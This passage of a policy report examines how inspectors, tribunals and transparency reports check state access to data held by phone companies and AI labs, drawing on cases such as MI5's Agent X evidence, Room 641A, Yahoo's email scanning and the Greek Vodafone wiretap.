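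The CTIVD's login gives it the best access of any of these reviewers, but only to the state's records. It doesn't extend to AI labs, whose logs might include transfers that the service never recorded.

### How the British commissioner's inspectors work

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) employs both the judicial commissioners who approve British warrants and the inspectors who check afterwards how public bodies used their powers. It oversees more than 600 bodies, including the intelligence agencies, police forces and local councils.

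IPCO (2025) describes how it inspects MI5's use of informants. MI5 sends a complete list of the informants it authorised during the period and can point out cases that may need attention. IPCO then chooses cases and reads the files. MI5 checks a draft of the report for factual errors. According to IPCO's *Inspection reports*, inspectors grade breaches as "critical", "priority" or "action", depending on how quickly the inspected body has to fix them.

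The inspectors can read only a fraction of the files. In 2023 they carried out 386 inspections, while public bodies made just under 360,000 authorisations, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*. That is more than 900 authorisations per inspection, though many are routine requests for phone records. Inspectors also choose cases from a list, so they can't pick one that MI5 left off it.

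IPCO relies heavily on the bodies it oversees to report their own errors, which they are required to do. The Commissioner tells the person affected only if the error caused significant harm and telling them is in the public interest. A breach of the person's privacy rights isn't enough by itself. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* has a chapter on errors and an annex on the serious ones. That year IPCO was still concerned about outdated IT systems for managing intercepted material, and its oversight extended to the use of AI with investigatory powers (IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report*).

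IPCO could inspect a British warrant for somebody's chatbot conversations as it would any other warrant. A lab's voluntary handover of a model to the AI Security Institute seems to fall outside IPCO's remit, because the institute isn't using a surveillance power when it accepts the model.

### The American privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programmes. It can read classified records at the agencies, but it has to ask the Attorney General to subpoena a company that refuses to hand over documents.

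In 2014 the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound legal basis. The board also tested the government's claims about the programme's value against the underlying cases, which few outsiders get to do. It found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the following year.

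The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the White House removed the three Democrats, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. The board's staff produced the 2026 assessment of Section 702 under their own name, which suggests that the board still couldn't issue reports. Staff can read files and count errors, but no bipartisan group of independent members has endorsed their conclusions.

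### Complaining about surveillance you can't prove

In an ordinary court, claimants have to show that something happened to them. People who suspect that GCHQ has read their chatbot conversations can't do this because the evidence is secret, so Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal doesn't require proof before it looks into a complaint.

The tribunal can assume that the surveillance took place and hear arguments in public about whether it would be lawful. It then examines the facts in private, without the complainant. The agencies must give it the documents it asks for, and it can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner for help. If it finds unlawful conduct, it tells the complainant and can order compensation or the destruction of the data. Otherwise it tells the complainant only that it has made no determination in his favour, whether the agency watched him lawfully or never watched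 him.

This procedure has uncovered surveillance that the victim could not have found. In 2015 the tribunal ruled that GCHQ had mishandled the communications of two rights groups. It first named one of them as an Egyptian organisation, then corrected this to Amnesty International. However, the tribunal relied on what GCHQ had found in its own systems. A complaint does not help if the agency's search misses the relevant record or the agency gives a wrong answer.

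### The data that MI5 should have deleted

MI5 keeps intercepted messages and bulk data in computer systems where its analysts can work on them. The bulk data includes records of who contacted whom and large personal datasets that mostly concern people of no interest to MI5. The law requires MI5 to review this material and delete what it no longer needs. MI5 failed to do so for years in parts of its systems.

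MI5's overseers learned of its compliance problems in early 2019, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) urgently inspected the agency that March, according to the UK government's *CIR independent verification report*. MI5 started a programme to fix the problems in July. Adrian Fulford, the Commissioner at the time, concluded that MI5 had undoubtedly held data unlawfully.

The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In January 2023 the tribunal found "serious failings in compliance" from late 2014 to April 2019 and blamed "widespread corporate failure" at both MI5 and the Home Office (Reuters, 2023). The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2023) notes that MI5 had already conceded that it broke the rules between 2016 and 2019 and should have told IPCO.

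MI5 had also left the tribunal uninformed, breaching its duty of candour in an earlier case about bulk data, according to Liberty's *Landmark Snoopers’ Charter ruling exposes years of rule-breaking by MI5* (2023). Liberty was a party to the 2023 case and describes it in its own favour, but MI5's concession makes the basic point hard to dispute.

The reviewers could not have found the breaches from the warrant applications alone, because these described how MI5 was supposed to handle the data. The evidence was in the storage systems, which held copies that should have been deleted. An inspector with a login like the CTIVD's could have compared the age of the files with the deletion rules, provided she knew that this part of the system existed.

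The tribunal criticised the Home Office for failing to make "adequate enquiries" while approving bulk warrants between 2016 and April 2019. Ministers could have asked MI5 to demonstrate that it was deleting data on time, without needing a login to its systems.

The same failure could occur with data from an AI lab. A judge might approve collecting one user's conversations, and the lab might hand over exactly what the warrant covered. The lab's log would match the agency's register even if the agency kept the conversations ten years too long.

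### How inspectors gave up a correct finding

Agent X was an MI5 informant. The BBC journalist Daniel De Simone alleged that X was a violent extremist who had abused two women, and that to terrorise one of them, known as Beth, X had told her he worked for MI5. In 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court for an injunction to stop the BBC from naming X.

A senior MI5 officer, "Witness A", stated in support that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied to De Simone that X was an informant. This was false, because in June 2020 MI5's head of communications, "Officer 2", had told De Simone in a series of phone calls that X was an informant, hoping to keep X out of a broadcast. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025), in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, set out how the false account got past everyone who was supposed to check it.

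The first to doubt MI5's account were the special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represented the BBC's interests in the secret part of the case. They asked for notes of the calls. The government replied that there were none, and that MI5 must have kept to its policy because it would have recorded any departure. The judges observed that the missing notes should have made MI5 less confident. MI5 also claimed that it had no policy of noting all such calls, but its media policy required staff to write up every contact. The advocates couldn't simply ask De Simone about the calls, because the rules barred them from discussing the secret material with him without permission.

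IPCO's inspectors got further when, in August 2022, they found a document in the file that authorised Officer 2 to tell the BBC about X. They concluded that he had told the BBC, and said so in a draft report that MI5 received in February 2023.

MI5 firmly denied it. The Commissioner, Brian Leveson, asked for documents from the time of the calls. MI5 had none, but sent copies of the evidence it had prepared for the High Court. IPCO accepted MI5's assurances and removed the finding from its final report in March 2024. It had also been reassured that De Simone's court statement did not claim that MI5 had confirmed X's role. But De Simone had told the court that Witness A's account didn't match his recollection, and he had never seen MI5's answers to the special advocates.

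IPCO points out that the disclosure to the BBC was not material to its inspection. IPCO had looked for a proper record of an important decision, found none, and strengthened its criticism of MI5's record-keeping. That is a fair defence of the inspection. But the false evidence remained uncorrected, and in June 2024, in the case Beth brought, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal let MI5 keep refusing to confirm X's role.

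The truth came out because De Simone had kept notes and recorded one of the calls. When he confronted MI5 in November 2024, the government's lawyers replied that it stood by "the entirety" of its account and invited him to provide evidence. On 13 December, members of MI5's legal team went to the BBC and listened to the recording. Five days later the government told the judge that the evidence might be wrong.

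MI5 then commissioned an internal investigation and an external review. Both concluded, without getting De Simone's account, that nobody had set out to mislead the court. The public version of the external review also left out IPCO's original finding. The High Court refused to rely on either inquiry, and the prime minister directed IPCO to investigate again.

The new investigators obtained "a great many documents" that the courts had not seen, according to IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025). Their leader, John Goldring, reported in July 2026 that Officer 2 had known throughout what he had done, and that others in MI5 had known too. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) adds that the Agent X file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry. Goldring also found that Officer 2 had never had proper authorisation to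 speak, so the document that led the inspectors to the right line of inquiry left some questions unanswered.

Beth's lawyer asked the High Court to begin contempt proceedings against MI5 officers and the director general. MI5's lawyer argued that this was neither necessary nor appropriate (LBC's *Britain’s top spy chief should face contempt proceedings*). In November the court decided that proceedings would not be in the public interest, but left the police free to refer any offences to prosecutors (Cyprus Mail's *MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence, court rules* (2026)).

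In this case the reviewers found the truth in the records they saw, but they could not sustain that finding once MI5 denied it, because any further evidence they requested had to come from MI5. Carr and colleagues concluded that all the independent checks on MI5 depend on its candour. Caroline Wilson Palow of Privacy International similarly complained to NPR Illinois (2025) that overseers place a huge amount of trust in MI5 to report its own errors.

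The Centre for Women's Justice, whose lawyers represent Beth, reports in *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* (2025) that the tribunal's president has proposed unannounced inspections to test whether public bodies are telling the truth. Such an inspection might have turned up some of the documents Goldring later found, but it would not have produced the recording, which was at the BBC. When a state has access to an AI lab's systems, the lab's log could provide similar evidence, but only if the lab kept it and an inspector were allowed to ask for it. De Simone was also a journalist who wanted to publish, while a lab with government contracts may have good reasons not to.

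### The senators whose phone companies kept quiet

Legislators can also be targets of the access they oversee. In 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general revealed that the department had secretly obtained phone records of members of Congress and dozens of their staff while looking for the source of a leak. The investigation, during the first Trump administration, covered Democrats and Republicans, including staff of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees.

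Wyden (2025) told his Senate colleagues in a letter that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile had never set up systems to notify the Senate when anyone demanded its records. The Senate's Sergeant at Arms, who manages its phone contracts, had required the major carriers to give this notice after Congress passed protections in 2020 for Senate data held by outside companies. One carrier confirmed that it had handed Senate data to law enforcement without telling the Senate, even though its new contract already required notice.

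The Senate could not have discovered this from its own records. It had a contract and no notices, just as it would have if nobody had ever asked for its data. The agencies that made the demands and the carriers that answered them knew about the requests, but neither had told the Senate. Wyden's staff found out by questioning the carriers.

All three carriers have since told Wyden's staff that they now give notice for phone lines the Senate pays for. The contracts don't cover campaign phones, which many senators use for official business. T-Mobile offered to include campaign and personal lines if the Sergeant at Arms flags them. Wyden also named three smaller carriers, Google Fi Wireless, U.S. Mobile and Cape, that notify every customer of government demands when the law allows.

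A parliament that relies on an AI lab to report government requests could end up in the same position as the Senate. The parliament could reduce this risk by requiring a report every month, even when there were no requests, so that a missing report would prompt a follow-up. A lab could still falsely report zero requests, and someone would have to inspect its records to catch that.

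## What cannot be checked when only the operator and the state hold records

An inspector who could read both the phone companies' and the agencies' records would have found the demands that the Senate never heard about. She would still have missed any access that neither side recorded, and unrecorded access could be what an inspector most wants to find at an AI lab.

### What an inspector can compare

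In this section, T stands for the accesses that actually took place, S for the state's record of them and O for the operator's record. S and O consist of registers, logs and files that an inspector can read if the law allows it, but nobody has a copy of T.

An inspector can compare each entry in the agency's register with the warrant or other authorisation behind it, roughly as Britain's IPCO inspectors do. This can identify improper access only if the agency recorded it. She can also compare the register with the lab's log. If the log shows that the lab sent the agency a file on 3 May and the register has no entry for that day, she can ask why.

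Neither check can detect an access that is in T but in neither S nor O, which is the set T \ (S ∪ O). If S and O match line for line, they may both be complete or both leave out the same accesses, and comparing them cannot show which.

An inspector can't find unrecorded accesses by reading more files. Suppose an agency has recorded 1,000 accesses, 10 of them improper. An inspector who reads 50 files at random has about a 40% chance of catching at least one improper access (1 minus 0.95 to the tenth power). Her chance rises to 89% with 200 files and 95% with about 260. But if the agency also made 10 accesses that nobody recorded, she would find none of them even if she read all 1,000 files.

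Officials who want to hide one instance of access have a good reason to keep the other files in perfect order, so tidy files may not show that the agency is careful in general.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many items two lists have both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They tag one catch, release it, and see how many fish in the next catch have tags.

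Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the state's record has 80 accesses, the operator's has 60, and 48 appear in both. The state recorded 48 of the operator's 60, or 80%. If it also recorded 80% of all accesses, there were about 100 in total (80 × 60 ÷ 48). The two records together contain 92 different accesses, so about 8 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that an access missing from one list is no more likely than the rest to be missing from the second. That is reasonable when the gaps come from carelessness, because a clerk's forgetfulness at the agency is unrelated to a server failure at the lab. It is a bad assumption when the gaps come from secrecy, because an official who asks the lab not to record an access will presumably leave it out of his own records too.

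Suppose there were also 50 secret accesses that both sides agreed not to record. The calculation would not change, and the estimate would still be 8 missing when the true figure was 58. If both sides listed the same 80 accesses, the estimated total would be 80 × 80 ÷ 80 = 80, with none missing. An inspector should therefore worry if the estimate is 8 missing, but take little reassurance if it is zero.

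### Five gaps

Records can fail in other ways too, and some are much easier to detect than others.

| Gap | State's record | Operator's record | What could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | An entry with the wrong legal basis, date or contents | Often a correct entry | Reconciliation, unless both sides wrote down the same falsehood |
| Omission by one side | Entry missing | Entry present (or the other way round) | Reconciliation |
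| Joint omission | Nothing | Nothing | Only evidence from outside the two records |
| Operator with no view of the access | Whatever the agency chose to log | Nothing, because the operator couldn't see it | A check of the state's record against authorisations, if the agency logged the access |
| Lawful access, unknown later use | A proper entry | A matching entry | A search of the agency's own storage and usage logs |

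A lab whose model runs on a closed government network, as Anthropic says Claude does at the Pentagon, has no usage records to compare with the state's. Checking that warrants covered the collection of data also doesn't show whether the state later kept it unlawfully, as MI5 did with data it had collected under warrants.

The FBI's dealings with three phone companies in the 2000s show how false entries and joint omissions come about. Under contracts from 2003 and 2004, the companies put employees in the office of the FBI's Communications Analysis Unit to answer requests quickly. Between March 2003 and November 2006 the unit issued 722 "exigent letters", according to the Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010). In these letters, agents cited an emergency to get phone records without a subpoena or a national security letter.

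The letters left some written record, but agents also asked for phone records by email, on Post-it notes, by phone and in person, the inspector general, Glenn Fine, told a House committee. In a "sneak peek", a phone company employee looked up a number and gave the FBI a preview of the available records. The FBI gave no written justification, and often nobody documented the request, according to NBC News' *FBI skirted law to get phone records*.

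Fine's office found informal requests covering at least 3,500 phone numbers. The Daily Herald's *Inspector General* reports that the office could not determine the full scope because the FBI's records were so poor.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that agents also made false entries in declarations for surveillance applications, attributing phone records to national security letters when they had used exigent letters or informal requests. A judge reading such a declaration would have had no reason to doubt it, but someone who compared it with the phone company's files might have, because the company would presumably have had no matching letter.

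In the Russian case, the European Court of Human Rights wanted phone companies to see each order so that someone at the company could refuse to act without one. At these three companies, the people who could have refused worked in the FBI agents' office. The safeguard failed even though the FBI hid nothing from them about the requests.

### The locked room at AT&T

From 2003, Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, ran a room on the seventh floor of an AT&T building in San Francisco, where the company's fibre-optic network met the wider internet. A splitter cabinet sent a full copy of the traffic on every fibre leaving that floor to Room 641A, one floor down. Only employees with NSA security clearances could enter Room 641A. The copying caused no measurable delay, according to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026), so customers had no way to notice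 it.

Several people at AT&T knew something was going on. EFF's *NSA Interviews AT&T Employees For A "Special Job" at AT&T* reports that Klein's manager told him the NSA was coming to interview a colleague for a job in the secret room. Klein also had copies of AT&T's wiring documents, which showed where the cables went. According to Talking Points Memo's *Today's Must Read*, he said AT&T had installed similar cabinets in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego.

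The operator's records and the state's are very hard to reconcile under this arrangement. AT&T's records listed one item, a splitter that ran day and night. The NSA could have run any number of searches on the copied traffic, and only its own systems would have logged them. Even the cleared AT&T employees who maintained the equipment may not have known what the agency was searching for.

In January 2006 Klein, by then retired, took his evidence to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which sued AT&T that year and the NSA in 2008. EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility* summarises testimony from Klein and an expert witness, J. Scott Marcus. It describes the equipment in the room as "well suited" to capturing and analysing large volumes of data, but this shows only what the equipment could do. In 2015 the judge in the NSA case held that Klein could not establish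 from his own knowledge what the room was for. His evidence that AT&T copied the traffic was strong, but he had never seen what happened to the copy.

### The program that Yahoo's security team found

In 2015 Yahoo's legal team received a classified demand from the NSA or the FBI to search all incoming email for a particular set of characters, according to a Reuters story carried in Fortune's *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016). Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its general counsel, Ron Bell, asked the company's email engineers to write a program to pick out matching messages and store them for remote retrieval.

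They did not tell the security team. The team found the program that May, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in. When the head of security, Alex Stamos, learned that Mayer had authorised it, he resigned.

The story relied on anonymous sources. Fortune's version cites two former employees and a third person, while AP's *Yahoo secretly scanned millions of customer email accounts, report says* cites three former employees and one other person. Yahoo called the story "misleading" and said that it interpreted every government request narrowly, according to *Yahoo denies surveillance claims amid privacy outcry* (2016). It added that no such scanning existed on its systems, which did not rule out scanning the year before. Reuters could not establish what the agencies were looking for or whether Yahoo had handed anything over.

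If the sources were right, the agency and Yahoo's lawyers would both have had the directive on file, so this was probably not a joint omission. An inspector with a security clearance could have compared the two records, but users could not. Yahoo also appears to have left the scanning out of its public report on government requests, according to *Yahoo scanned users' email for U.S. intelligence agencies* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2016), an article on the congressman's website.

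An operator's record can also be scattered among people who don't talk to each other. If an inspector had asked Yahoo's security team about government scanning in the days before it found the program, the team could honestly have told her there was none. At an AI lab, she would have to ask the lawyers, the engineers who run the servers and the staff who deal with government customers, and then check whether their answers agree.

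Stamos told his staff that because of a programming flaw, hackers could have read the emails the program stored. There is no evidence that anyone did, but a file about the government's demand would not have shown it if they had.

### The Greek wiretap

In 2004 and 2005, hidden software on Vodafone's Greek network let someone listen to the mobile phones of more than 100 people, including the prime minister and senior members of his cabinet. The targets also included military officers, human rights activists and journalists. The government said the tapping began in June 2004, two months before the Athens Olympics, while The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* puts the start in August.

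Normally, only Vodafone and the Greek state would have had a record of a wiretap. According to the official account, neither knew about these taps. An inspector comparing their records in January 2005 would have found no entry for the taps on either side, and so no discrepancy to investigate.

Vodafone's supplier, Ericsson, discovered the tapping and told Vodafone on 4 March 2005. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), a senior Vodafone manager ordered staff to deactivate and remove the software on 8 March, and informed ministers on 10 March. Removing the software first probably warned the eavesdroppers and made them harder to trace. The public heard nothing until 2 February 2006.

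On 9 March, between the removal and the call to ministers, Costas Tsalikidis's mother found him dead in his flat. He was the Vodafone manager responsible for accepting Ericsson's software, so he would have been an important witness, but nobody has established that he had any part in the wiretapping. Prosecutors found no sign of a crime against him, although they thought his death was causally linked to the wiretapping case. The European Court later ruled that Greece had not investigated the death effectively.

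A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million for failing to protect its network, according to EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine* (2006). Leyden's *Vodafone fined €76m over Greek wiretap scandal* reports that Vodafone rejected the fine and complained that officials had not yet questioned Ericsson.

Suspicion later fell on the United States. In 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for William Basil, whom The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) identifies as a CIA official. According to Statewatch's *GREECE*, a prosecutor then proposed putting him on trial, but his whereabouts were unknown.

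A former senior US intelligence official told The Intercept that the NSA had installed its equipment with the Greek government's approval, to help protect the Olympics, and had promised to switch it off afterwards. He said the agency did so but left the equipment in place, and later switched it back on without telling the Greeks, the US ambassador or the CIA's station chief in Athens, the most senior American intelligence officer in the country. The official is unnamed, and Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, refused to discuss the matter.

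Ericsson found the software because it could observe the network independently. An AI lab also has suppliers, such as the company that owns its data centre, and they might notice traffic that the lab has missed or does not want to disclose.

Greece also strengthened the operator's record. According to the *Annual Report 2015* of ADAE, the communications privacy regulator, a 2008 law requires phone companies to log how they manage the software in their exchanges, and ADAE can inspect their equipment and software. ADAE later used its audit powers to investigate whether the intelligence service was tapping a member of the European Parliament and a journalist. An audit at a phone company reportedly confirmed the tapping, although the company's legal adviser had tried to stop the audit, according to Eurasia Review's *Another MEP And Journalist Latest Victims Of ‘Greek Watergate’*.

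The Supreme Court prosecutor then issued an opinion against such checks. ADAE's head replied that no state body could exercise preventive control over the authority (Keep Talking Greece, 2023). An operator's log can evidently expose surveillance that the state won't acknowledge, which may be why the audit met so much resistance. The log would not have helped if the intelligence service had tapped the phones without going through the company.

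### Wouldn't somebody talk?

A sceptic could reply that all three cases became public. Large-scale secret access takes engineers, lawyers, managers and analysts, and sooner or later one of them tells a reporter. Officials know this, so fear of a leak may deter some of them even where no inspector can check.

Leaks can expose secret access, but they are slow. Klein went to EFF more than two years after he started running the room next to the splitter. Yahoo's scanning stayed secret for about 17 months after the security team found it. In Greece, the wiretapping went on for at least seven months before Ericsson noticed, and Vodafone and the ministers then kept it from the public for almost eleven more. It is still unclear, two decades later, who carried out the wiretapping.

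People with direct knowledge may also keep quiet. Stamos resigned over the Yahoo program, but the announcement of his new job at Facebook in June 2015 did not mention any problems at Yahoo. The public learned of the program in October 2016, when Reuters reported it, citing unnamed sources.

The number of people who know the secret also matters. Suppose each of them independently has a 1% chance of leaking in any year, a guess used only for illustration. The chance of a leak within three years is then 99.8% with 200 people and 14% with five. A program that scans every message probably needs a fair number of people to build and run it, while copying one user's conversations or one set of model weights might need only an agent and an engineer with the right login.

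Room 641A, Yahoo and Vodafone Greece show that secret access can become public. Nobody can calculate from such cases how often it does, because the number of cases that stayed secret is unknown.

### Proving that nothing happened

It is harder to prove that a lab never gave an agency off-the-books access than to prove that it did, because a single email could be enough to show access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same problem between countries that want to check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. A government can credibly describe what one research team does, but it is very hard to show that no other team is doing something forbidden.

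A negative claim can still be supported, because a search that finds nothing is evidence if it would probably have found something. Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab has given unrecorded access. She then searches in a way that would uncover such access 80% of the time, perhaps by interviewing engineers separately and examining network traffic, and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall to about 2% (0.02 ÷ 0.92). If she only reconciles S with O, which cannot uncover a joint omission, her estimate should stay at 10% however carefully she reads. These numbers are also invented, and the 80% would be very difficult to justify in a real inspection.

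Harack and colleagues describe three ways verifiers cope. Verifiers start from what the other side has declared, because a declaration is specific enough to test. They look separately for omissions and inconsistencies. They also rely on some resources being limited, so the more of a resource the other side can account for, the less is left for anything hidden.

At an AI lab, that resource could be the running time of its chips. If a lab has 100,000 chips and can account for 99% of their time, any hidden work uses at most 1,000 chips on average, assuming the inspector knows about all the chips. That would limit the size of any model the lab could train in secret, but 1,000 chips could still run an existing model on a very large number of private messages.

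The method is much weaker against simple copying, which takes almost no chip time. An inspector could instead measure how much data leaves the building. That might expose the theft of model weights, which can run to a terabyte or more. It would probably miss the copying of a few thousand users' conversations, because they would be a tiny part of the data that a busy chatbot sends out every day.

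## What operators are allowed to publish about state requests

The public cannot read the agencies' records or the labs', so it mostly has to rely on transparency reports. Companies usually publish these every six months, listing how many government requests for user data they received and how many they answered.

### What the labs count

OpenAI sorts requests into three kinds. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, cover details like a user's name, email address and payment history. Content requests, such as search warrants, cover what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced. In an emergency request, an agency asks for data without a legal order because somebody's life may be in danger. OpenAI can decline these requests, and in the second half of 2025 it disclosed data in one of ten such cases.

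Anthropic uses the same three categories. The last column of the table covers US national security demands, which companies may report only as a range.

| Lab and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | National security demands in the same report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | No entry |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 0–249 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | Not given with these totals |
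| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–99 for all of 2023 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–99 for all of 2024 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0–99 for all of 2024 |

State requests to OpenAI for content grew elevenfold between its first and last reporting periods, to 146, which is still very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. When Anthropic updated its transparency page on 23 July 2026, its newest request report still covered the second half of 2025.

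The number of requests is a poor guide to how many people they affect. Pfefferkorn notes that if OpenAI can find the account behind a known prompt, it can probably also list every account that entered a given prompt. A warrant for such a list would make the lab search every user's conversations but would add only one to the count. OpenAI's policy requires agencies to identify the accounts they want, which should rule this out. But Google complied with similar warrants for location data, which came to make up more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. EFF wants AI companies to count bulk orders separately.

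Police obtain some conversations in ways that the lab's count doesn't include. Anthropic generally asks agencies that want a business customer's data to go to that customer first. If a bank then hands over its employees' chats, the request doesn't appear in any Anthropic report. According to a Washington Post article in the Daily Herald, chatbot transcripts in court cases often came from searches of users' own devices. The reports also leave out government testing of models under agreements, because the testers don't ask for any user's data.

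The bigger technology companies tend not to report requests for AI chats separately from their company-wide totals. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* lists 27,412 law enforcement requests about consumer accounts in the second half of 2025, with no separate figure for its Copilot chatbot. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* explains what the company may disclose from Gmail, YouTube, Google Voice and Blogger, but not from Gemini. The overview in Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* breaks requests down by country but doesn't separate out those for conversations with Meta AI. The former xAI, now SpaceXSI, has a page telling police how to submit a request, but the page gives no figures.

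### What a secrecy order hides

A secrecy order bars an operator from telling the user about a request, but the operator may still be able to count the request in its published statistics. Microsoft includes such requests in its totals. It received 1,823 secrecy orders in the second half of 2025, attached to 32% of the legal demands it got from US law enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic don't report how many of their requests came with a secrecy order, so readers can't tell how many of the users in the table know that the government asked about them.

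Some secrecy orders expire, and OpenAI promises to notify the user when that happens. But *Digital Sneak and Peek* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that these orders can last indefinitely and that prosecutors routinely justify them with boilerplate. In 2018 the Justice Department subpoenaed Apple for communications data on two Democratic members of Congress, and secrecy orders hid this until 2021. A bipartisan bill, the NDO Fairness Act, would limit how long the orders last and require courts to check that no less restrictive measure would work.

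The disclosure rules for surveillance court orders are even stricter. According to Microsoft, current law bars a company from ever disclosing that it received a particular order.

### What a band of 0–99 hides

Before 2014, US companies could not publish anything about national security demands. Microsoft and others sued, the government agreed to let them publish rough numbers, and Congress wrote the arrangement into law in 2015. PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* summarises the four permitted formats. A company can report twice a year in bands of 1,000, 500 or 250, or once a year in bands of 100.

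Reports that use narrower bands give less detail about the types of request. According to the statutory text on FindLaw, a company that uses bands of 500 can list orders for content and non-content separately, but one that uses bands of 250 must report a single total that includes the FBI's national security letters. Anthropic chose the annual format with bands of 100, which also combines the categories and has a one-year delay.

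Anthropic reported "0–99" for 2024, which could mean that it received nothing or that it received 99 court orders for complete conversations. It reported the same range for 2023, so the true number could have risen or fallen by as much as 99 between the two years. Its report for the first half of 2025 gives an exact zero for every ordinary kind of request, but a few lines later it uses the 0–99 range again.

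The upper limit is still useful because it means that, unless Anthropic's report is false, US agencies did not use national security orders to target hundreds of its accounts in 2024.

Bands obscure much less when the numbers are large. For the second half of 2025, Apple reports between 500 and 999 FISA requests for content, covering between 77,500 and 77,999 accounts. An uncertainty of 500 hardly matters in the account total. Readers can also calculate from the two bands that an average request covered between 78 and 156 accounts, probably because one Section 702 directive can cover many targets. OpenAI's figure could go from 0 to 249 without anyone outside noticing, and readers would learn of a change only if it reported 250–499.

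### Twitter's lawsuit

Twitter tried to get rid of the reporting bands. In 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report on the national security demands it had received in the second half of 2013. According to EFF, the FBI would not let it publish the total number of surveillance orders, even in a band such as 1–99. Unlike a band that starts at 0, a band that starts at 1 reveals that the company received at least one order. Twitter sued later that year, arguing that the restriction violated its First Amendment right to free speech.

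The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against Twitter in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* in March 2023. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a government to pass, because the FBI had restricted speech based on its content. The government needed a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn restriction, and the judges decided that it had both after reading classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see.

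Twitter also argued that the law gave it too few procedural safeguards, relying on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship (Willamette Law Online, 2023). The court rejected that argument too. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2024, so the ruling still binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

### Is the secrecy justified?

The state has a good argument for keeping an individual order secret during an investigation, because a suspect who hears about it can delete messages or flee. Its argument for hiding totals is that adversaries can learn from them which services the agencies can reach. If a few foreign agents start using a small company's chatbot, and the company's next report shows that national security orders have risen from zero to three, the agents might well guess that the orders target them. Small totals reveal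 the most, and the AI labs' totals may be small. Judge Daniel Bress's opinion for the Ninth Circuit, quoted by First Amendment Watch, held that courts must give "due regard" to the government's interest in public safety.

Microsoft argues that secrecy should be a temporary exception and that people need more information to trust the system. FAI argues that nobody can challenge a search they don't know about. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) complains that the reporting bands would make a company that received no national security letters appear to have received some.

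The government's case for secrecy seems weaker for old totals than for current orders. It already publishes how many people it targets in total under Section 702, without saying which companies hold their data. A spy would probably learn little in late 2026 from the exact number of orders Anthropic received in 2024. The classified evidence in the Twitter case may have answered this kind of objection, but the public can't read it.

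### Warrant canaries

Some companies try to get around secrecy orders with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have never received a certain kind of secret order. If an order arrives, the company drops the statement so that readers can infer what happened. This assumes that a government can't easily force a company to lie, even if it may be able to force it to keep quiet. No US court has clearly settled whether that works, and a judge might treat removing the statement as disclosing the order.

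Apple's first transparency report, in 2013, included a canary, a statement that the company had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law behind the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Apple's later reports omitted the statement. Readers suspected an order, but the government had meanwhile changed its rules on what companies could publish, and Apple's lawyers might have cut the statement for that reason. Reddit dropped its canary from a report in 2016, and its chief executive would say only that he had been advised not to comment.

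A canary can also work only once, because the operator removes the statement after the first order and readers cannot learn from it about later ones. EFF and several partners ran a website that tracked canaries, but closed it in 2016, partly because changes in the statements were hard to interpret.

Apple still publishes a similar statement, though it doesn't call it a canary. In its latest report, Apple says that "to date" it "has not received any orders for bulk data". People would notice if Apple removed that sentence. But the sentence covers only orders that Apple itself considers bulk, and Apple evidently doesn't count FISA requests for more than 77,000 accounts as bulk.

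### The British notice to Apple

In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice that reportedly concerned Advanced Data Protection. This optional feature encrypts iCloud backups so that even Apple can't read them. British law banned Apple from revealing that the notice existed. The public found out because somebody told the Washington Post, which published the story on 7 February.

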